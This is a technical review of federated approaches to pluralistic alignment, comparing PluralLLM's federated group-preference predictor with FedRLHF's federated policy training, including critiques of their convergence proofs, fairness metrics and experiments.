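# Federated Learning for Pluralistic Alignment: PluralLLM and FedRLHF

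## Background: how groups can train a shared model without pooling their data

Federated learning trains a shared machine-learning model while the data stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which combines the results into one model. Two papers apply this method to pluralistic alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) trains a small model to predict how different groups would answer survey questions. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model that produces the answers, using feedback that each participant keeps private.

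PluralLLM and FedRLHF both start from the standard method for fitting a language model to human judgement, and both are justified partly by a known fault in that method.

### RLHF and the pooled reward model

The recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, break it into three steps. Developers begin with a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on good examples of the task at hand. Next they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and train a separate reward model to score the preferred answers higher. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

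$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers and $r$ is the score. When the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty applies if the policy moves too far from the model produced in the first step.

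The problem arises in the reward model. Suppose group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the comparisons and its members prefer response $y_1$ with probability $p_u$. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a single reward model fits the pooled data best when it predicts $\sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$, the average of the groups' preferences weighted by their shares. For example, if 90% of the comparisons come from people who choose a long answer over a short one 80% of the time, and the rest come from people who choose it 10% of the time, the pooled prediction is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. The smaller group lowers the prediction from 80% to 73%, but reinforcement learning against that score still pushes the policy towards long answers for everyone.

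Chakraborty and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on IMDb film reviews. The majority cared about positive sentiment and very little about length, while the minority wanted concise text and did not care about sentiment. A short, cheerful review would have suited both groups, but RLHF with one reward model produced very positive text that did not meet the minority's preference for brevity.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In a small, noise-free test in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026), keeping distinct patterns of preference separate during reward learning raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But larger groups do not always fare better. In one dialogue experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the smaller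 group had positive average reward scores and the larger group negative ones.

### What a pluralistic model would do instead

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that RLHF treats disagreement between people as noise, and they define three alternatives to averaging people's preferences. On a policy question, for example, 60% of a country might answer yes and 40% no.

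An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, so a user would read the case for yes and the case for no. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A steerable model answers from the point of view of a specified group or outlook, such as that of rural pensioners. A distributionally pluralistic model matches the spread of answers in a population, so over many runs it would answer yes about 60% of the time.

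Sorensen and colleagues describe drawbacks to each definition. Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor decision creates false balance. Steering a model by broad categories can reduce a group to a stereotype. Matching a distribution requires choosing a population to match, and the model then reproduces harmful opinions as often as that population holds them.

The definitions can also overlap in one system. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places Group Preference Optimization, the method PluralLLM builds on, under steerable pluralism and lists the survey data behind it as a benchmark for distributional alignment. Both categories fit PluralLLM well because its predictor represents one group's viewpoint at a time and returns the distribution of that group's answers. PluralLLM does not involve Overton pluralism.

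### Federated learning and FedAvg

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train a shared model on what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading that data. It calls the participating devices clients. In each communication round, a server sends the current model to some or all of the clients, each selected client trains it on local data, and the server combines the results they send back.

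Their rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and its local training ends with parameters $w^k$ (the numbers that define a model), the new shared model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k .$$

Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks can produce a usable model if the networks started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit-recognition models, training the two models in each pair on different sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg relies on this result by giving all clients the same model at the start of every round. Clients can then do many training steps between exchanges,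 which in the experiments cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with exchanging after each step.

The weights $n_k/n$ make the federated objective identical to the average error over all the clients' examples pooled together. If every client takes one gradient step (a small adjustment that reduces the error) on all its data, the result is the same as one step on the pooled data. With more local training, the match is only approximate. FedAvg therefore changes where the data are stored but not how much each client counts, which matters for pluralism because a client with nine-tenths of the examples still gets nine-tenths of the weight. Keeping raw data with the clients does not by itself make the method private, because updates can reveal something about the data behind them.

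### PluralLLM: predicting how a group would answer

PluralLLM is a federated version of Group Preference Optimization (GPO), which Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) developed for a single computer. GPO leaves the language model unchanged and adds a separate, small model that predicts preferences. This predictor is a six-layer transformer, the type of neural network that language models use.

The training data come from opinion surveys and give the fraction of a group that chose each answer to each question. Zhao and colleagues used, among other data, surveys from 14 countries. A question with four options yields four examples for each country. Each example pairs an input $x$, which represents the question together with one option, with a number $y$, the fraction of the country's respondents who chose that option. To obtain $x$, the researchers run the text through a language model and average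 the internal vectors that it computes for the words. Srewa and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of the LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. All countries that answered a question have the same inputs for it, so Nigeria and Japan, for example, differ only in their $y$ values.

Training works like a repeated quiz. The algorithm picks a group $g$ and splits its $n$ examples at random into $m$ context examples, whose $y$ values the predictor sees, and $n-m$ target examples, whose $y$ values it has to estimate. All options of one question go to the same side of the split. With $C$ for the set of context examples and $T$ for the set of target examples, the objective is

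$$J(\theta) = \underset{\text{groups, splits}}{\text{average}} \; \sum_{(x,y) \in T} \log p_\theta(y \mid x, C).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to maximize the average probability that the predictor assigns to the group's real answer, given the context examples and the target question. The loss is the negative of this quantity, so training minimizes it. To support the quiz format, GPO ensures that the order of the context examples doesn't affect the prediction and that each target estimate depends on the context but not on the other targets. A final step rescales the estimates so that they add up to one across each question's options.

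Because the split changes every time, the predictor learns the general skill of inferring a group's opinions from a sample of them, so it can handle a group that took no part in training. The user supplies some of the new group's answers as context, and the predictor estimates the answers to the other questions without any change to its parameters. In a test on Nigeria, Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than ten context examples were enough to improve the predictions.

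In GPO one machine holds every group's data and works through the groups in turn. Srewa and colleagues made each group a client. They took the same set of groups as GPO, assigned 60% of them to training and held back 40% to test the predictor on unseen groups. The groups computed their Alpaca embeddings (the $x$ vectors) once, at the start. In each round every training group ran six local passes, drawing new context and target questions each time, and sent its predictor's parameters $\theta_g$ to the server. The server then applied FedAvg with the original weights:

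$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{g} p_g\, \theta_g^{t}, \qquad p_g = \frac{|D_g|}{\sum_{g'} |D_{g'}|},$$

where $|D_g|$ is the number of examples that group $g$ holds. This went on for 1,300 rounds. Only the small predictor travelled back and forth, which is far cheaper than exchanging a model of Alpaca's size.

A client can be as large as a whole country, in which case a pollster must still collect individual answers and add them up before training can start. Countries don't have to share the resulting tables with one another or with the server, but citizens still have to share their answers with the pollster.

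PluralLLM also does not align a language model. Alpaca only supplies the vectors, and the predictor can rate the options of a question but cannot generate text. Srewa and colleagues note that the predictor could serve as a reward model for RLHF, but leave that to future work. They tested this later the same year in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025). In that paper, the language model Gemma-2B-it answered survey questions, each country's predictor scored the answers locally, and the server merged the scores into one reward for PPO.

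### FedRLHF: training the policy on private feedback

Fan and colleagues federated the reinforcement learning itself. In FedRLHF the clients jointly train the policy, and each client has its own reward:

$$R_k(s,a) = R_k^0(s,a) + \lambda H_k(s,a)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next piece. $R_k^0$ is the intrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and $H_k$ is the feedback from client $k$'s users. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much that feedback counts. One experiment used the language model GPT-2 and five simulated film-review platforms. The intrinsic reward measured fluency, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human feedback. The total reward was a weighted mix of the two, with a different weight for each platform. In another experiment, on film recommendations, each client was a single user.

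One round of the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current policy parameters $\theta_t$ to all $K$ clients, and each client overwrites its local copy with them.
2. The client lets the policy act, collects feedback on what it did, computes $R_k$ and adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. It repeats this $\tau$ times.
3. The client subtracts the parameters it received from those it now has, and sends the difference $\Delta\theta^k$ to the server. Prompts, feedback and reward model stay where they are.
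4. The server adds the plain average of the differences to the shared policy: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \Delta\theta^k$.

This procedure is designed to maximise the mean of the clients' expected rewards, with all clients weighted equally. Under assumptions about the rewards and gradients, Fan and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best shared policy.

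Fan and colleagues describe FedRLHF as personalised because each client's local training follows that client's own feedback. By the end of step 2, the local copy has moved towards what the client's users like. But step 1 of the next round overwrites that copy, and the algorithm's final output is a single policy that everyone receives. For personalisation to last, a client has to keep something of its own. Fan and colleagues say that in practice clients can retain partly fine-tuned parameters or personal embeddings, but the algorithm as they state it contains no such step. Their film recommender offers another route because it takes a user's identity as an input, so the same parameters can give different users different predictions. A general chatbot policy without such an input would give two clients with opposite tastes the same distribution of answers to the same prompt.

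### One round with two groups

Fan and colleagues use "FedAvg" for the plain average, while McMahan and colleagues and Srewa and colleagues use it for an average weighted by the number of examples.

Suppose group A has 900 examples and group B has 100, and one parameter of the shared model starts at 2.0. Local training raises it to 3.0 in group A and lowers it to 1.0 in group B.

Under PluralLLM's rule the weights are 900/1,000 and 100/1,000. The new value is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.8, so the model has gone most of the way to where group A wanted it. Under FedRLHF's rule each group has a weight of 0.5. The changes are +1.0 and −1.0, their average is zero, and the parameter stays at 2.0. (That one server averages parameters and the other averages changes is immaterial. Applying 0.9 and 0.1 to the changes also gives 2.8.)

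Neither rule weights groups by population. In PluralLLM, an example is one option of one survey question, with a percentage attached, so a country gains weight when the data cover more questions, however many people live there. India and New Zealand are both among GPO's 14 countries, and they would count equally if pollsters had put the same questions to both. FedRLHF's rule gives every client equal weight, so the outcome depends on who registers as a client. If group A joined as nine clients of 100 examples each, and all nine made the same change, it would hold nine of the ten equal shares and the parameter would again move to 2.8. The published algorithm and its theorems use equal weights, but in the film-recommendation experiment Fan and colleagues weighted clients by their number of examples.

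| | PluralLLM | FedRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who the client is | A whole group, such as a country | A single user or an organisation, such as a review platform |
| What the clients train | A small preference predictor | The policy itself |
| What each client sends | The predictor's parameters | The change in the policy's parameters |
| What comes out | A predictor that estimates a group's spread of answers from a sample of them | One shared policy, plus any local versions that clients choose to keep |

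## Theory: what has been proved about convergence and about whose preferences count

Fan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far FedRLHF's training falls short of the maximum of $J(\theta)$, the mean of the clients' expected rewards. Other papers deal with whether that maximum would suit any particular client.

### FedRLHF's convergence bound

The theorem requires six assumptions, five of which only set bounds. The gradient of each client's objective changes at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters do and has length at most $G$. Gradients estimated from a batch of answers scatter around the true gradient with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and their mean squared length is finite. Each piece of human feedback has magnitude at most $H_{\max}$.

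The sixth, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, is much stronger:

$$2\mu\,\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)\big) \le \|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the best setting of the parameters and $\mu$ is a positive constant. The condition requires the objective to be steep wherever the policy is far from optimal. This rules out plateaus and local maxima below the global maximum, so a training run that reaches a point with zero gradient has reached the global maximum.

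Even a policy with one parameter can violate this condition. Suppose there is one prompt with a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0, and the parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the good answer to $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gap to the optimum is $1-p$ and the gradient is $p(1-p)$, so the condition becomes $2\mu \le p^2(1-p)$. As $p$ approaches zero, so does the right-hand side, and no positive $\mu$ works for every $\theta$. A policy that is nearly certain of the bad answer rarely produces the good one, so it gets almost no signal to change. If $p$ stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the condition holds, with $L/\mu$ at roughly 20.

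Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the PL condition is strong for reinforcement learning. They argue that algorithms such as PPO, which limit how far the policy moves in one step, make it more reasonable, and they cite earlier proofs that use it. But the condition concerns the shape of the objective, which limiting the step size does not change. The condition also conflicts with the assumption that gradients have length at most $G$. Under the PL condition, following the gradient downhill from any suboptimal policy makes the gap to the optimum grow without limit, but the bound on gradients keeps that gap at or below $G^2/2\mu$. Only a constant objective can satisfy both assumptions for all parameter values. Restricting them to a bounded region removes the conflict, provided that training stays inside that region.

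Given these assumptions and a step size of $1/(L\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the number of local steps, the theorem gives this bound after $T$ rounds with $K$ clients:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_{\text{avg}})\big] \le \frac{L}{\mu T}\big(J(\theta^*) - J(\theta_0)\big) + \frac{G^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu K} + \frac{L}{\mu}\lambda H_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the shared parameters over all rounds. The first term is what remains of the initial gap, and it shrinks with more rounds. The second comes from the size and noise of the clients' updates, and it shrinks with more clients. The third is proportional to the maximum influence of human feedback on the reward, and it doesn't shrink with more rounds or more clients.

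For example, if $L = 10$, $\mu = 1$, the initial gap is 1, $G^2+\sigma^2 = 4$, $\lambda H_{\max} = 0.1$, and there are 10 clients and 100 rounds, the three terms are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The bound is then 1.3, which is larger than the gap before training. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that training harms the policy, though it doesn't show that it does. With unlimited rounds and clients, the bound would still be 1.0.

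A second theorem starts from a target gap and allots a third of it to each term. For a target of 0.3 in the same example, it requires 100 rounds, 20 clients and $\lambda H_{\max}$ of at most 0.01. Feedback would then count for at most a tenth of what the example assumed, which is awkward for a method meant to follow feedback. The theorem also gives the sample count as $K \times T$, or one per client per round, although each client takes $\tau$ steps and uses a batch for each.

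### Checking the proof

Judging by the appendices, the bound does not seem to follow as stated. In the proof, the policy's improvement in one round is a gain proportional to the squared gradient, minus a loss that comes from the objective's curvature and grows with the squared length of the averaged update.

The proof bounds that length by dropping every product of two different clients' updates, on the grounds that the clients are independent and their stochastic gradients have zero mean. Only the noise in those gradients has zero mean, because each client's update moves in a direction that increases its objective. If 10 clients all raise a parameter by 1, the square of the average update is 1, but the proof's formula gives 0.1. Adding clients can average out the noise $\sigma^2$, but it doesn't reduce the movement that the clients share.

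The treatment of local drift has a similar problem. Clients' gradients change as their local copies move away from the shared policy, and the proof drops part of the resulting error because it is tiny for small step sizes. But the proof then sets the step size to $1/(L\tau)$, which is not small enough to justify dropping it. The dropped term is $K/L$ times the noise term that the proof keeps, so the two are equal in the worked example, and with 1,000 clients the dropped term would be 100 times the noise term.

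The factor that multiplies each round's progress also contains an algebra error. The lemma gives $1 - Lh\tau/2$, where $h$ is the step size, but the preceding line implies $1 - L/2$, which is −4 in the example and would guarantee no progress. Splitting the same product differently does produce the lemma's factor, but the neglected term is then $K$ times the one kept, and the second term of the example rises from 0.2 to 2.2.

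These faults look fixable. A standard analysis would use smaller steps, divide only the noise by $K$, and keep a term for drift that shrinks with the step size. It would also require more rounds.

Nothing in the derivation produces the feedback term, $\lambda H_{\max}$. Fan and colleagues subtract it from each round's progress as a worst-case adjustment for human feedback, but the objective $J$ already contains the feedback, so a step that raises $J$ needs no such correction. The subtraction makes the guarantee weaker but not false. Without it, the published formula would give 0.3 in the example instead of 1.3. The sample-size theorem would also no longer require extra samples for personalisation itself, although stronger feedback could still raise $G$, $\sigma$ and $L$.

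A theorem about the intrinsic reward alone would need a similar term, since feedback can draw the policy away from maximizing that reward. The resulting loss is at most $2\lambda H_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Finally, the proof bounds the average of the gaps over all rounds, while the theorem refers to the gap at the averaged parameters. For a dome-shaped objective, the gap at the averaged parameters is no larger than the average gap, but a neural network's objective can have a valley between two good settings. This fault is the easiest to fix, because the algorithm may return the last round's parameters instead. The proof already bounds the gap there, and the first term of that bound is multiplied by $1-\mu/L$ every round.

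Even a repaired theorem would need the PL condition. It would also apply only to plain gradient steps, whereas the experiments used Q-learning for film recommendation and PPO with the Adam optimiser for reviews.

### The personalisation theorem

Fan and colleagues measure personalisation by how far a client's policy departs from the shared one. Their score $P_k$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over situations. They first show that the shared policy's average intrinsic reward is at least that of the clients' own policies minus a penalty:

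$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,(R_{\max} + \lambda H_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{the average of } \sqrt{P_k}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest intrinsic reward. The penalty is too large to be informative in many cases. Let the maximum total reward per step be 1 and $\gamma$ be 0.9. A client that changes the probability of one of two answers from 50% to 57% has a score of about 0.01, and if all clients do this the penalty is 28. Total discounted reward can only range from −10 to 10. The derivation also relies on an unproved claim that no situation becomes more than twice as common under a client's policy.

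The proof of the next theorem shows that, for a feedback weight $\lambda$, personalisation is *at most* a constant times $\lambda^2$ and the global performance penalty is *at most* a constant times $\lambda$. This is weaker than the theorem as stated, in which personalisation increases in proportion to $\lambda^2$ as $\lambda$ rises, while global performance falls and the need for samples grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Both bounds would hold even if users gave every answer the same mark, in which case their feedback would have no gradient and no weight on it would personalise anything. If users rewarded the same things as the intrinsic reward, a higher $\lambda$ could improve global performance. The claim about samples depends on a term containing $\lambda$ that first appears in this proof and is absent from the earlier theorem it cites.

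### Two analyses from 2026 that do without the PL condition

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, studies a different way of training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer of each pair, relative to a frozen reference model. In the federated version, clients take local DPO steps and the server applies FedAvg with weights based on data size. With $F$ for the overall loss and the other symbols as above, the bound when all clients take part is

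$$\text{average of } \|\nabla F\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(\theta_0) - F^*)}{h\tau T} + \frac{2Lh\sigma^2}{K} + 8L^2h^2\tau\kappa^2 .$$

The new quantity $\kappa^2$ measures disagreement between clients as an upper bound on the average squared distance between one client's gradient and the overall gradient. Halving the step size cuts the disagreement term to a quarter but doubles the first term. FedRLHF's bound has no equivalent of $\kappa^2$, so it is the same whether or not the clients agree.

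The result is also weaker without the PL condition, because it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen on a plateau or a minor peak. The formulas for $L$ and $\sigma^2$ also assume log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of each answer is linear in the parameters, apart from a normalising constant.

Jiang also argues that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\tau\kappa^2/S$ or $\sigma/\sqrt{ST}$ in the worst case, with $S$ clients taking part per round. The first term cannot be a lower limit for every $T$, because the upper bound falls to zero if the step size shrinks suitably as $T$ grows. The experiments used an 82-million-parameter model and five clients with 120 preference pairs each. Six local steps did better than one, but the step size of 0.0001 made the disagreement term negligible, so the experiments don't settle the effect of disagreement.

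Wang, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization*, avoid computing gradients. Each client nudges its assigned block of the policy's parameters in a random direction, asks a local panel whether the new behaviour is better, and sends back a single bit. The bound is again on the size of the gradient, and it includes errors that more rounds alone can't remove, because a panel that sees a finite number of examples can't reliably tell two similar policies apart. Larger nudges make the policies easier to compare but also make the search coarser.

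In simulated robot tasks, Wang and colleagues got similar results with 1, 5, 10 and 15 clients when the total number of trials was fixed, as their theory predicts. But all the panels shared one underlying reward. The design depends on this, because if the panels disagreed, each block of the policy would reflect the preferences of whichever client held it.

### Why one reward cannot suit every group

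A perfect convergence proof for FedRLHF would show that training maximises the clients' mean reward. A group can still do badly at that maximum. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary RLHF and its pooled reward model. They compare the best policy for group $u$ with the policy that the pooled reward produces, and judge both by the group's own reward. The shortfall is at least

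$$c \cdot \epsilon\,\big(1 - \eta(u)\big),$$

where $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $c$ collects constants such as the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model. Small groups with unusual preferences have the largest guaranteed shortfall. The proof sketch squares the mismatch between the two rewards, which would suggest a square on $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ as well, but the conclusion that the shortfall is positive does not depend on this.

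The result requires $\epsilon$ to be positive, meaning that group $u$ differs from some other group more than any remaining group does. This excludes groups in the middle. For example, if three equally large groups choose an answer 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the theorem covers the two outer groups but not the middle one, whose rate the pooled model predicts exactly.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. At a ratio of ten to one, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

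Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a separate reward for each group and looks for the policy whose worst-served group does best:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u]$$

As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. The algorithm repeatedly finds the group with the lowest expected reward and takes a PPO step to raise that group's reward. If nobody has labelled the groups, it assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. On the same two groups, the resulting policy beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for the majority and 60.0% for the minority. A policy trained with a single reward, when the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, won 55.1% and 45.1%. GPT-4 judged the responses to only 50 prompts, so the drop for the minority is more convincing than the small difference for the majority.

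MaxMin-RLHF produces a different compromise but doesn't remove the conflict, because one policy can't be the favourite of two groups that want opposite things.

### Rules between the minimum and the maximum

The mean and the minimum belong to one family of reward aggregation rules, which Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, derive from six axioms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. For $N$ groups that give an answer the scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the combined reward is

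$$r_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes the plain average. It approaches the minimum score when $\alpha$ is large and negative, and the maximum when $\alpha$ is large and positive. Suppose two groups score answer A at 1.0 and 0.0, and both score answer B at 0.4. The plain average ranks A first, at 0.5 to 0.4. With $\alpha = -1$, A's score falls to 0.38, so B ranks first. FedRLHF's objective corresponds to $\alpha = 0$ when the clients differ only in their rewards.

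Scores learned from comparisons cause a practical problem for every rule in the family except the average. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores changes neither the model's predictions nor the winner under the average. Under the minimum, however, that group now looks well served, and the policy may ignore it. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each group before they can say which group is worst off.

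People may also exaggerate their preferences. Park and colleagues note that users of online rating systems can submit extreme scores to pull the overall result towards their view. They design a system of costs under which each person does best by reporting honestly. People in this system assign probabilities to the possible answers instead of picking one. FedRLHF has no comparable safeguard, and its server cannot inspect the feedback behind an update.

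### Opposite winners from the same preferences

In federated training, the compromise can also emerge from the updates without an explicit rule. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, asks which rule such a process follows. Several agents each hold a policy for the same prompt. In every round, each agent chooses the policy with the highest score on its own preferences after subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The reference is either fixed or an average of the policies that the agent observes. Answers are scored either by a fixed standard or by how often they beat the answers that the observed agents currently give.

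One example has three agents and three possible answers. The central agent strongly prefers the first answer, with rewards of 6, 0 and 0.3. The other two mildly prefer the second, each with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. The pattern of who observes whom gives the central agent a quarter of the long-run influence and the others three-eighths each.

When the reference is averaged and the standard is fixed, the size of the rewards matters. The first answer gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and the second gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three agents settle on the first. When the standard is averaged too, only the probability of winning a comparison matters. The central agent is almost certain to prefer the first answer, but that probability can be at most 0.5 above an even chance, so the agent contributes at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The other two prefer the second answer with a probability of 0.73, which is 0.23 above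 even, so together they contribute 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17 and the second answer wins.

The first answer would win under FedRLHF's objective, with a mean reward of 2.0 against 0.67 for the second. If the designers capped every reward at 1, the means would be 0.33 and 0.67, and the second answer would win. Assuming bounded feedback, as FedRLHF does, therefore means choosing how much a strong preference can count. FedRLHF's film experiment kept feedback between −1 and 1.

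Agents in Vojnović's model find the exact optimum in each round, whereas FedAvg's clients take a limited number of gradient steps. They also average their policies' log-probabilities instead of averaging parameters as FedAvg does. The two averages coincide for log-linear policies but generally not for neural networks. His main theorems do not cover the usual star-shaped arrangement, in which clients copy the server's model and the server then averages theirs, because influence alternates between server and clients. He considers this a minor restriction, since letting any agent keep some weight on its own policy removes the problem.

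The star is simple enough to work out directly for exact steps and log-space averaging. If the shared policy is $q$ and client $k$ has reward $r_k$ and penalty strength $\beta_k$, its best local policy is proportional to $q\,e^{r_k/\beta_k}$. Averaging the logarithms gives a new shared policy proportional to

$$q \cdot \exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{r_k}{\beta_k}\Big).$$

Over many rounds, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest sum of $r_k/\beta_k$ across clients. A client with half the penalty strength of another therefore counts twice as much, even though the server weights all clients equally. In FedAvg, a client that takes more or larger local steps can gain influence similarly.

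## Experiments: alignment and fairness across groups

Srewa and colleagues tested whether PluralLLM loses accuracy by keeping each country's data separate. They trained the same predictor with FedAvg and with GPO's original pooled method, using the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

PluralLLM bases its alignment score on the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical. The printed formula averages the distance itself, but the researchers treat higher scores as better, so they presumably subtracted the distance from 1.

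On the 40% of countries held back from training, the federated predictor scored about 4% higher than the pooled version. It also converged "46% faster", reaching 95% of its final loss value at round 634, while the pooled version needed 1,180 epochs.

But a federated round involves more training than an epoch of pooled training, with six passes for each country instead of one. By convergence, each country had made 3,804 passes in federated training, compared with 1,180 in pooled training. Federated training therefore needs about three times as much computation, though it could still take less time because countries can work in parallel. The extra training may also explain part of the 4% gain.

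### What the Fairness Index measures

Srewa and colleagues measure fairness by how much alignment scores vary between groups. They divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean to get the coefficient of variation (CoV), and convert it into a Fairness Index:

$$\text{FI} = \frac{1}{1+\text{CoV}^2}$$

The index is 1 when all groups have the same score, but it stays close to 1 even when the scores differ considerably. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the CoV is 0.125 and the FI is 0.985. If one of two groups scored zero, the FI would still be 0.5. The index also doesn't measure how good the scores are, so two groups that both score 0.2 have an FI of 1.

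PluralLLM's FI was close to 1 and, before convergence, averaged a negligible 0.04% higher than that of pooled training. The lowest score of any country would be more informative, but Srewa and colleagues report only the mean.

### FedRLHF on film ratings and reviews

Fan and colleagues tested FedRLHF with simulated feedback. For film recommendation, they treated 10 users from the MovieLens dataset as clients and trained a small neural network to predict whether a user would give a film at least four stars. A program stood in for each user. It added noise to the user's real rating and flagged predictions that were more than half a point too high or too low. It also indicated which of two films the user preferred.

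Over five rounds, average accuracy across five runs rose from 62.9% to 77.7%. The model learned some users' tastes much better than others'. In the last round, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of a user's films ranged from 0.06, close to what a random order would give, to 0.61.

The accuracy figures are inconsistent. Fan and colleagues describe the global figure of 77.7% as a weighted average of the clients' accuracies, but in their appendix those accuracies range from 55.5% to 75.3%, so their average can't be above 75.3%. They also don't compare the result with pooled training or with users training alone, so the experiment doesn't show that federation helped.

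With 50 clients, the gap between the best-served and worst-served users widened during training. Fan and colleagues interpret this as increased personalisation, but it could also mean the model was leaving some users behind.

In the review-writing experiment, each of the five simulated platforms held about 10,000 IMDb reviews. The platforms' average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds. After roughly 1,500 samples, it stayed above the reward of a model trained on the pooled data. Fan and colleagues credit the diversity of the platforms' data, but the pooled model was trained on the same data. The experiment used only one random seed, so the lead may be due to chance.

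The platforms also had compatible goals. All five rewarded fluent, positive text, giving sentiment a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and fluency the rest. These weights average 0.5, so FedRLHF's mean reward weights sentiment and fluency equally, as the middle platform's does. The local models did adapt to their platforms. At a sentiment weight of 0.9, for example, sentiment improved and fluency declined. Including a platform that rewarded negative reviews would have made the test harder.

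### Adaptive reward aggregation

In a 2025 study of federated RLHF, Srewa and colleagues had the server merge the countries' scores instead of model updates. They compared four merging rules: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule of their own. For each survey question, the policy either estimated how a typical group would distribute its choices or ranked the options. Each country's score depended on how well the policy's output matched PluralLLM's prediction for that country.

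The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups that have done badly so far. If $h_g$ is group $g$'s past alignment score, its weight is

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}.$$

Two groups with histories of 0.9 and 0.7 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88. For $N$ groups with current rewards $r_g$, the combined reward is

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

If the current rewards are also 0.9 and 0.7, a small improvement for the second group raises the combined reward about 12 times as much as the same improvement for the first.

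However, the rule switches to a plain average whenever the FI of the current rewards is at least 0.9. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 have an FI of 0.985, so the server would not use the adaptive weights in this example.

This probably happened in the experiments too. Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule with rewards based on cosine similarity or Wasserstein distance, two measures of how closely distributions match. On these measures, the FI was already 0.97 or 0.98 before PPO began. The adaptive rule would then have been the same as averaging, and the two rules' results are tied almost throughout.

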